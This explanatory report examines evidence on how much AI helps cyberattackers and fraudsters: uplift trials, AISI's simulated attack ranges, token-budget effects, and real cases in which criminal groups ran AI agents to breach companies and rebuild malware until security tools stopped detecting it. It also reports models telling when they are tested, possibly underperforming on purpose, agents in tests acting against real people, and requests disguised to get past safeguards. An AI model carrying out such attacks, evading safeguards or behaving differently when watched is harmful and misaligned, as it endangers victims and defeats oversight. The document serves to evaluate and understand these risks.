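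Talos also had to judge attackers' skill largely from the same material that showed their results. An attacker tends to look more skilled when their agents break into companies than when their project keeps failing, so this would make skill and success seem more closely connected than they are. The newbie Fadilpašić described, who breached 14 companies, does not fit the pattern.

### A trial with a control group

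The banned accounts and the logs cannot show what the same attackers would have done without AI. RAND ran a trial for the AI Security Institute to measure the difference AI makes, although the participants were volunteers rather than criminals. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of them access to AI and had everyone attempt challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

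The differences in how often people with and without AI completed a whole attack chain were mostly not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. On the easiest of the three chains, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The speed comparison includes only people who finished, so it would understate the gain if AI helped some slower people finish.

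A non-significant result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, especially in a trial of this size. If the participants had formed four equal groups of about 39 people, the margin of error for a difference between two groups could be as large as 22 percentage points, so a real gain of 18 points could easily fail to reach significance.

The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, because the AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to get started. This is roughly the reverse of the GTG-1002 campaign, where skilled people set up the operation and the AI carried it out.

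The trial is also dated. Participants used chatbots running models that included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models were among the best in August 2025, but several newer generations have since been released. When Sperisen and colleagues retested the challenges, Claude Code solved all of them with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. One model used progress that another had already made on a target, so not every attempt started from scratch. Even so, the trial's results are now weak evidence of what a novice can do with current tools.

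In a similar case from biology, mid-2025 models did not significantly help novices in the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues in November 2026, analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Even if the novices' lack of practical experience contributed to the result, the models' mistakes were therefore also a problem.

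In other trials, how much AI helped varied with the model and the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear tasks. In one, AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. In another, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same family.

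Results from a large hacking contest suggest the opposite of RAND's trial. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day event with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a great deal from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The contest involved agents rather than chatbots, and teams were not randomly assigned to use them, so weak teams that used agents may have differed from other weak teams in ways unrelated to AI.

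### Results, requests and gains

These studies seem to contradict one another on skill largely because they measured different things. Talos found that skill matters enormously, Guru and colleagues found that it barely predicts risk, and RAND's trial suggests that the least skilled people may gain the most.

| Source | Who was compared | What was measured | Finding about skill |
|---|---|---|---|
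| Talos | Attackers with different levels of skill, nearly all using AI | The quality of what they built and achieved | Skilled attackers did far better |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts, all using AI | How worrying each case was | Weak link with risk (*r* = 0.28) |
| Aguirre and colleagues | People with AI and people without it | The difference in how many finished | Novices gained more on the easiest chain, but the evidence is weak |

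Talos and RAND can both be right because a person can gain little from AI and still get a better result than someone who gains a lot. If, for example, 5% of novices and 60% of technical people could finish a task without AI, the gains from RAND's easiest chain would raise those shares to 23% and 65%. An investigator who saw only the people with AI would correctly conclude that skill largely decided who succeeded, while an experimenter who also saw the people without AI would conclude that it helped the novices more.

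Talos and Guru and colleagues differ mostly because Talos looks at results and Guru and colleagues look at requests. A novice who asks an agent to steal passwords and move through a company's network can get a high risk score whether or not the attack works. An expert can benefit greatly from a request that looks routine. The two measures overlap because the risk score includes observed impact where Anthropic knows about it. But Anthropic often can't see what happened outside its own systems, so an attack that failed and one that ruined a company might look much alike.

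The word "uplift" adds to the confusion because sources use it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, because it implies an improvement and because researchers use it for several distinct questions. RAND uses it for the difference between two randomly chosen groups. Anthropic's September 2026 report uses it for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. Anthropic's investigators have to judge this from the speed, scale and depth of the operation, because they have no second attacker without AI to compare with.

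The same report has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which is still hard to reconcile with Talos's view that unsophisticated attackers get substandard results. Anthropic gives strong examples, but it chose them because they were notable. One is the lone hacktivist, who wrote a custom scanner and managed a team of agents, and so was hardly a beginner. Talos describes several unskilled attackers who struggled, but its cases do not show how common this is.

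The most plausible explanation is that skill matters most for tasks at the edge of what the AI can do. On RAND's challenges, newer agents needed almost nothing from the user, so an expert would have had little to add. The operators of Hephaestus wanted a system that could carry out one attack after another unattended, which is harder, and good design made a big difference. If this is right, Talos's finding will hold for each year's most ambitious attacks, while novices catch up with experts on the previous year's. Giving novices and experts the same agent on cases of known difficulty would test this better than either company's selection of cases.

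### The person and the AI as one system

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose separating the human's contribution from the AI's by testing three conditions on the same task: people working alone with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Many uplift trials leave out the AI working alone, so a person who succeeds with AI might just be passing along the AI's answer.

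If H, AI and HAI are the scores in these three conditions, Vaccaro and colleagues define two ratios:

- the uplift ratio, *U* = HAI / H, which compares people with AI to people without it
- the synergy ratio, *S* = HAI / max(H, AI), which compares the pair to whichever does better alone.

A high *U* with an *S* below 1 means that AI helps people a great deal but would do even better alone. The scores in Zhang and colleagues' biology study fit this pattern, giving an *S* of about 0.51 on the molecular biology test and 0.70 on LAB-Bench. The comparison is slightly unfair to the novices because it uses the best of several models, which they could not have identified in advance.

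In Tang and colleagues' hacking contest, the best agent's score rose from 4,900 to 5,700 points with human help, so *S* was at most 1.16. It would be lower if the helpers could have scored more than 4,900 by themselves. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

The uplift ratio can mislead when nobody succeeds without AI, which may be the most dangerous case. *H* is then zero and *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new ability, which deserves the highest level of scrutiny. But in a small trial, one lucky success in the AI group and none in the other would also make the ratio infinite. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of a gain. An increase in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives a *U* of 5, while an increase from 50% to 90% gives only 1.8, though it adds ten times as many successful people.

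Vaccaro and colleagues address part of this problem by calling for trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. If a result is not statistically significant, they want researchers to test whether the effect is small enough to be safe, instead of reporting that they found no difference. RAND's trial would need such a test before anyone could read it as reassurance.

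RAND's study tested people with and without AI, and its follow-up tested an agent working almost alone on the same challenges, so together they come close to covering all three conditions. But the agent used newer models, so dividing one set of results by the other would mix the human contribution with months of progress in AI. Human trials are slow, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is alarming. The formula would have to account for more than the model, because much of the change between RAND's two studies may have come from replacing a chatbot with an agent that could run the attack itself.

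## How closely tests resemble real attacks

The volunteers in RAND's trial, and the agent that later outdid them, attacked systems that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders because they are concerned about ecological validity, which is how far test results carry over to real settings. In a hacking test, this depends on whether anyone defends the network, whether setting off alarms has consequences for the attacker, how messy the systems are, whether the attacker has to find a way in, and how clearly the testers spell out the goal.

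### Three simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from initial scouting to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The score for each run is the number of steps the model completes before it finishes or uses up its computing budget. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so its seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets testers see progress before any model can finish. But it treats all steps as equal, so the score doesn't show how much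 of value a real attacker who got stuck at step 18 would already have stolen.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed the range in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the failure was not evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

Within weeks, a newer version of the same model did better, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten runs are too few to measure these differences precisely. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing a run, their totals over ten runs would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower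 are probably better evidence that the model had improved.

AISI also has a set of shorter tasks that each test a single skill, such as taking apart a program to see how it works. The six longest would each take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved all six on every attempt, although it needed more computation for one of them. It still failed The Last Ones seven times out of ten, so a model can have the separate skills without being able to combine them reliably.

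Easy tests also make models look more alike than they are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes skeptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the importance of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. But when two models both score close to 100%, the test can't show which is better or by how much.

AISI has since built a series of harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a fictional research company with separate sections for its general business, administrators and researchers. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The models started on an attacker's machine without any login details. AISI told them to recover a scrambled form of the password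 for the research section's main administrator account, but gave them no plan for doing so.

| Range | What it simulates | Defences | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network with a planted route through it | None | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, its newer version 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial controls | None | Mythos Preview none, its newer version 3 of 10 |
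| Zero Energy | A research company's network with no planted route | Automated security software, but nobody responding to alarms | GPT-5.6 Sol none, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, about three times as long as its fastest, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. Thesis9 reports that AISI had not seen this approach on its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies a success rate of at least 78% on this network (at 95% confidence) but doesn't show how often it would succeed on a different one.

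### With and without defenders

AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges were easier than many real networks. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Defenders could make a large difference because a long attack gives them many chances to stop it. If they had a hypothetical 2% chance of catching and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the attacker would get through all 32 with probability 0.98³², or about 52%. A model that would otherwise finish six times in ten would then finish about three times in ten. At 5% per step, it would finish only about once in ten. A model might also attack more quietly if detection could end the attack, so its behaviour on an undefended range may not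 show how stealthy it can be.

Zero Energy only partly fills this gap. Its security software could block some actions automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or removed the intruder. A real security team would have had plenty of time to do both during a 15-hour run. AISI also had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Turning it off may have made the administrator's password easier to reach.

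In 20 experiments, researchers set AI agents imitating state-linked hacking groups against AI defenders on two simulated networks. The attackers took over between two and 12 machines in each of the ten experiments on the enterprise network. In the ten on the military network, the defenders always won or forced a stalemate. This pattern held whichever group the attackers imitated and whichever model ran the defence. In eight of the enterprise experiments, the attackers took over the defenders' management software and used it to control other machines. Adding a defender therefore doesn't always make a network safe. But the two networks differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference protected the military one.

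AISI has also let models look for flaws in a staging copy of its own systems that has the same detection and defences as the live version. It reports that every model it tried found something worth fixing. This test is more realistic in one way, because nobody designed the system as a puzzle, but finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

A test network without defenders is realistic enough for some victims. Many small companies have nobody watching for intruders at night, and some have nobody watching at all. The automated attack that Google traced to exploit_agent succeeded even though it left obvious traces. A test on an undefended network may therefore overstate how well a model would do against a bank but give a fair idea of how it would do against a small business.

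Making tests more realistic can also put real people at risk. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers gave agents internet access because real attackers have it, then restricted it after some agents acted against real people. Zero Energy had no internet access, so the models, unlike a criminal's agents, could not look anything up or download new tools.

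### Getting in, clutter and a clear goal

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both start with the attacker already inside the network. Zero Energy was supposed to start outside, but a router error let the models make their connections look internal, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into any of the computers exposed to the outside. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version, which would show whether a model that moves easily through a network can also get into it.

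For many criminals, the main achievement is breaking in. The attacker in the AWS case did so largely by trying weak passwords, which a carefully designed range may not have. Zero Energy has no real employees to reuse passwords and none of the old, half-forgotten machines that accumulate in companies. It also has no cloud systems, which most organisations now use. These omissions give an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through and understand.

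A real network can be easier to break into than a test network. Models accidentally reached live systems during several security tests in the summer of 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Zero Energy was probably harder to break into than those systems, since experts had reviewed its design and had not deliberately left a way through.

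Another way to make tests realistic is to use real software. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra challenges built on real products, and the model found and exploited several zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, some were in widely used software and mobile devices. Nobody planted these flaws for the test, so the results apply directly to the same software elsewhere. But an attacker would still have to find a victim who uses that software, reach the victim's system, and do something useful once inside.

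Deciding what is useful can be difficult. The models on Zero Energy had to recover one particular password, so they could tell when they had finished. A criminal inside a company's network has to work out which files matter, whether to keep going or leave, and how to make money from the result. People still made most of these choices in the cases Anthropic disrupted. The range provides no evidence about whether a model could make them, and it doesn't show whether a model could keep its access for weeks or do serious damage.

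### How tests can understate the danger

Most of these differences would make a test overstate what a model can do against a real company. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can also understate it, for instance when a model fails at something a human could easily handle.

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck too early in Cooling Tower for the test to measure what it could do with the industrial controls. An attacker with ordinary office-network skills might have helped it past the early part and then let it continue. AISI did not test a person and model working together on Zero Energy either, and it expects that a person steering the model could improve the results. This is one reason it describes those results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

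Testers can miss a model's weaknesses when they split an attack into separate tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that testing only individual tasks underestimates the operational risk. For a model working alone, such tests seem more likely to overestimate the risk, since they hide failures that would stop a real attack. For a model with a competent human partner, the scores may be more accurate, because the partner can connect the tasks.

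Biology tests have similar problems. Laws and treaties on biological weapons restrict what researchers can test, so they often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues also point out that evaluations generally test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several, and conclude that it is unclear whether the results overestimate or underestimate the risk. Biologists also lack the many real attacks that cyber researchers can compare their tests with.

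Models can often tell when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test in 96% of alignment evaluations. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A model might also fail a task on purpose, but a success still shows that it can do the task.

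### The case against capability scores

Even a perfectly realistic test would not show whether anyone will use the ability or how much harm they would do with it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers had been treating success in a test as direct evidence of risk. A normal risk assessment identifies a hazard, then estimates its frequency and consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies the hazard. The score helps estimate the frequency, because attackers prefer tools that work, but it is not enough on its own.

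Attackers are also more likely to adopt an AI tool if it saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, works for people without expertise, and gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. The harm then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and language models write such messages well and cheaply. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave out free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was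 probably not what had been holding criminals back.

Researchers who measure how convincing a model's scam emails are may be measuring the wrong skill. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, because anyone who replies is likely to be easy to fool. A model that writes more convincing emails could be less useful to these scammers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite research on adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool an AI system. The paper that started much of this research had more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of criminals doing harm with the main mathematical technique for making such inputs. Researchers can therefore spend a decade on a threat that is real in the laboratory but hardly exists outside it. The warning is fair, but a shortage of known cases is weaker evidence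 when successful attackers want to stay hidden.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote a test of 100 questions that an attacker might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as how to search a part of the Linux operating system for stored passwords and keys. Earlier tests had sometimes used requests that no serious criminal would make, such as asking for step-by-step instructions for making money with ransomware. The leading models usually complied with the realistic questions but were only moderately accurate, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. But none of their questions covered getting into a network or moving from one computer to another inside it.

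The misuse reported since then supports their general argument better than their rating. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, but no immediate disaster followed. By September, cyberattacks had still not increased to match the record number of flaws that software makers were fixing. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate.

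Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, with incidents reported by organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software that security professionals had developed for testing defences, and running it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let attackers carry out more of them. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common without attackers exploiting a larger share of newly discovered flaws.

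Lukošiūtė and Swanda had listed most of these reasons for adoption. They had also expected new kinds of attack to matter more, but very little about these attacks was new. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Using familiar methods cheaply and often was enough to cause a noticeable rise. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals.

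Their moderate rating also applied to people asking a chatbot for help. Within a year, attackers were handing much of the work to agents, so the rating covered only a small part of the problem. A capability test can still give early warning, particularly if cheap models follow the best ones after a delay. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in cyber skills, and the gap later narrowed. Ordinary criminals may therefore have access to the capabilities a leading model shows in a test within months, even if few of them could use the leading model itself.

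### A more realistic test of fraud

Researchers at AISI tried to meet similar objections outside hacking. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, worked with police and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and scams in which someone impersonates a company's chief executive. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two requests for each stage, so a complete conversation had 12 requests. Some versions stated the criminal purpose openly, while others disguised it, for instance as research for a security presentation.

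Tests that split a crime into harmless-looking requests are realistic. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes how the 2025 espionage campaign appeared to Anthropic's systems as thousands of small tasks, each of which could have come from an ordinary security worker. In the fraud test, models helped more with harmless-looking requests than with openly criminal ones.

Mai and colleagues tested 14 models and used another AI model to grade their 20,088 responses on a six-point scale. For how ready the responses were for criminal use, 88.5% got one of the two lowest grades, meaning a refusal or only generic information. Another 5.6% reached the fourth grade, meaning the material could be used immediately. That share was 22.5% for models with their safety training removed. The researchers concluded that text models gave criminals relatively little help unless the criminals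 worked hard to get around the safeguards.

The percentages make the models look safer than they might be in practice, because a criminal doesn't need every answer to be good. If each of the 12 requests in a conversation independently had a 5.6% chance of getting ready-to-use material, about half of all conversations would produce some. At 22.5% per request, about 95% would. The true shares are probably lower, because a model that refuses one request may well refuse the next, and because the useful answers came disproportionately from a few models. Even so, the share of conversations that produce something useful would be a better measure of the danger than the share of responses.

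The test is also unrealistic because the imaginary criminal never reacted to an answer. Mai and colleagues fixed all 12 requests in advance to isolate the effect of how a request was framed. A real criminal could rephrase a request after a refusal, ask for corrections or switch to another model. The test also had no victims and used only text, although a scammer might want a cloned voice or a fake photograph. It is a much better measure of how much a model helps with planning and writing a fraud than of how many people would lose money.

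### What a real victim shows

If an AI agent steals a company's data, the theft is direct evidence that the attack works against that company, which a simulated test can't provide. The agent has to find a way in, the old machines are real, and the defenders are whoever works there.

It is much harder to tell from an attack on one victim how the agent would do against another. Criminals look for easy victims, and the attacker AWS reported on moved on when a network was well protected. The hacker Fagerland watched used agents that got into only about 8% of the websites they tried. Those successes are excellent evidence about the weakest websites on the list, but the agents could have failed on the rest for many reasons, including safeguards, poor instructions or a lack of time.

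AISI had a similar problem with its first two ranges. Mythos Preview's results showed that it could attack small, weakly defended networks, but not how well it would do against strongly defended ones. A hundred more real attacks on companies with weak security wouldn't show that either. Zero Energy is artificial, but in some ways it is better evidence about hardened networks than most crimes are, because experts at least tried to make it hard.

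Investigators can make a real case more informative by describing what the attacker had to overcome, especially whether the software was up to date, whether a password alone was enough to log in, whether anyone noticed the alarms and how quickly they reacted. The victim's importance is a poor guide to how difficult the attack was. Artex, the attack software that the NCSC was seeing most often in November, was reportedly also behind a break-in at the European Commission. But a large institution can have excellent security and still have one neglected server, and an agent that finds that server has shown much less capability than one that gets past the institution's other defences.

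## How hard evaluators and attackers work to draw out a model's abilities

When an agent fails to break into a company, the company's defences may have been good, or the user may have stopped the agent too soon. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours when they were stopped at 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the limit to 50 million let them complete tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. Comparing a test with a crime can therefore be very misleading if the evaluator and the attacker put very different amounts of effort into using the model.

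### How evaluators draw out an ability

Evaluators usually start by reducing refusals. The developer can give them a version with fewer safeguards, or, if the model is open-weight, they can train the refusals away themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tested the effect of removing safeguards on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found a bigger difference in larger models. Its measure multiplies how often a model responds to dangerous questions by how well it does on harmless ones. A model that gets 80% of the harmless questions right but responds to only 10% of the dangerous ones would score 8%. If it responds to 95% of the dangerous questions once the safeguards are gone, its score rises to 76%, although it has learned nothing new. The score would be too high for a model that is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

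Evaluators then give the model tools and a scaffold. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of hacking ability, ran each model in its developer's own coding agent where one existed, and supplied common hacking tools with short instructions. It stopped an agent after two hours, or sooner if the agent reached 150 steps on a task about breaking into websites or 500 steps on a task inside a network. Such limits make it affordable to compare many models, but they can also cut off runs that would have succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy network took more than five hours, so none of its 12 successes would have finished within a two-hour limit.

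A model that gets a question wrong may get it right if it can try again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. Extra answers multiplied scores by 1.11 on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and by 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, models gained 25.2 percentage points from extra answers if the researchers told them whether each one was right, and 9.3 points if they did not.

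Some of these gains overstate the models' abilities, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. A real user without the answer key would have had to pick the right one. This is less of a problem in hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

Training the model on the task takes more work. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small open model on puzzles from a hacking contest for high-school students. They let the model attempt 54 practice puzzles, then trained it on its 33 successful runs. It then did better on puzzles it had not seen. Training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from repeated tries.

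How hard an evaluator should work to draw out a model's abilities depends on which attackers the evaluator has in mind. One developer's safety policy calls for as much effort as those attackers could make, including further training, better prompts and teams of agents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this part of the policy at 75% and recommended that the company state what resources it assumed attackers had.

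### Token limits and time horizons

The figures of two and 14 hours are time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a chosen success rate, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task in a set of self-contained hacking tasks, then measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, so the longest horizons are the least certain.

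In November 2025 AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results for software tasks from the research nonprofit METR imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than expected from AISI's trend.

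AISI made all these estimates with the 2.5-million-token limit, which it knew was too low to show what the models could do. It kept the limit to make results from different years comparable, and because without it the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, newer models gained more than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend became about 60% steeper. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the lower limit, a 60% steeper trend would double it about every 2.9 months. An evaluator who keeps the old limit will therefore underestimate the newest models by more each year, and will also underestimate the pace of progress.

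The increase from two hours to 14 is nearly three doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. So a low token limit alone could make a leading model look about a year behind. The 14-hour figure is rough because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's set, which AISI estimated at 12 hours.

A token limit restricts models more on long tasks because those tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

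Until late 2025, evaluators had less reason to worry that token limits would hide a model's abilities. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, explains that earlier models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly added cost without improving results. Models released from November 2025 onwards could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with 10 million to 50 million tokens.

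McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens helped much more with some kinds of work than with others.

| What changed | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (AISI) | Self-contained hacking tasks | Time horizon up from about 2 hours to about 14 |
| From 1 million to 10 million tokens (McFadyen and colleagues) | FrontierMath | Up 11.7 points, on only 12 problems |
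| From 64,000 to 5 million tokens (McFadyen and colleagues) | Humanity's Last Exam | Up 11.9 points |
| From 16 million to 30 million tokens (McFadyen and colleagues) | SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test | Up 0.3 points |
| From 16,000 to 10 million tokens (McFadyen and colleagues) | HealthBench, a test of medical advice | Up 0.3 points |
| Less than $36 of computing on retries and better prompts (Wei and colleagues) | High-school hacking puzzles | Success rate up from 58% to more than 81% |

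The two small gains probably have different explanations. Evaluators already gave models a large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, and McFadyen and colleagues less than doubled it. On HealthBench they multiplied the budget by more than 600, but performance barely improved. A model cannot check medical advice by running a program, as it can with code, and AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work.

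Even tests with larger budgets don't show the most a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues looked at ten models on AISI's self-contained hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The tests also used deliberately simple methods, the same for every task, so a team that tailored its software to one task could probably do better.

### What the extra effort costs

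An attacker can easily afford most of these evaluation runs. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Most of Irregular's runs cost up to $20, and a few cost nearly $100.

Many short runs can be a better use of money than one long run. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An attacker could buy 25 of the short runs for the price of one long run. If each short run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time. But if the task needs more than 2 million tokens, all 25 will fail. The average success rate doesn't show which kind of task the attacker has. Irregular suggests comparing the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed) at different token limits.

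The 40% improvement that Wei and colleagues achieved for under $36 also depended on retries, since they compared a single attempt with the best of several. The cheapest method had the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before trying again. Their model and puzzles are far behind what attackers use now, so the exact figure no longer matters much. But the improvement required no expert knowledge, so an unskilled attacker could have achieved it too.

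Retrying works well when failed attempts have no lasting effect. An attacker can take apart their own copy of a program as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around this by building a copy of the victim's system, improving the agent on the copy, and attacking the real system once. Evaluators who report only the best of many attempts may therefore overstate how well an agent would do on its first attempt against a live system, unless the attacker has practised on a copy.

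### Attackers with months to practise

Some attackers practise. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including at least two undergraduates, that ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products. The agents tested their attacks on the group's own copies of the products and revised the attacks until they worked. One workflow yielded more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group also saved its target lists and standing instructions so that each session began where the last had ended, whereas in most tests a model starts each run with nothing saved from earlier ones.

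A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, applied the same idea to its malware. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government and armed forces. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and, if so, rebuilt the tools until they were no longer detected. The people in the group mostly improved the agents' written instructions. This was effectively elicitation, and the group could measure its progress against real security products. Anthropic warns that, "at least in theory", such a group could get past new defences faster than defenders can build them.

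The extortion crews that Anthropic groups together as GTG-50014 relied more on volume. They appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Often the crews gave agents only a general goal and did not themselves understand the victim's systems. In one case they broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic says agents did nearly all of the work in that operation. The crews also stole victims' access keys for AI services, and used one for about three weeks of further attacks. Attackers using a stolen key don't pay for the computing, so they have little reason to stop a run before the victim notices the charges.

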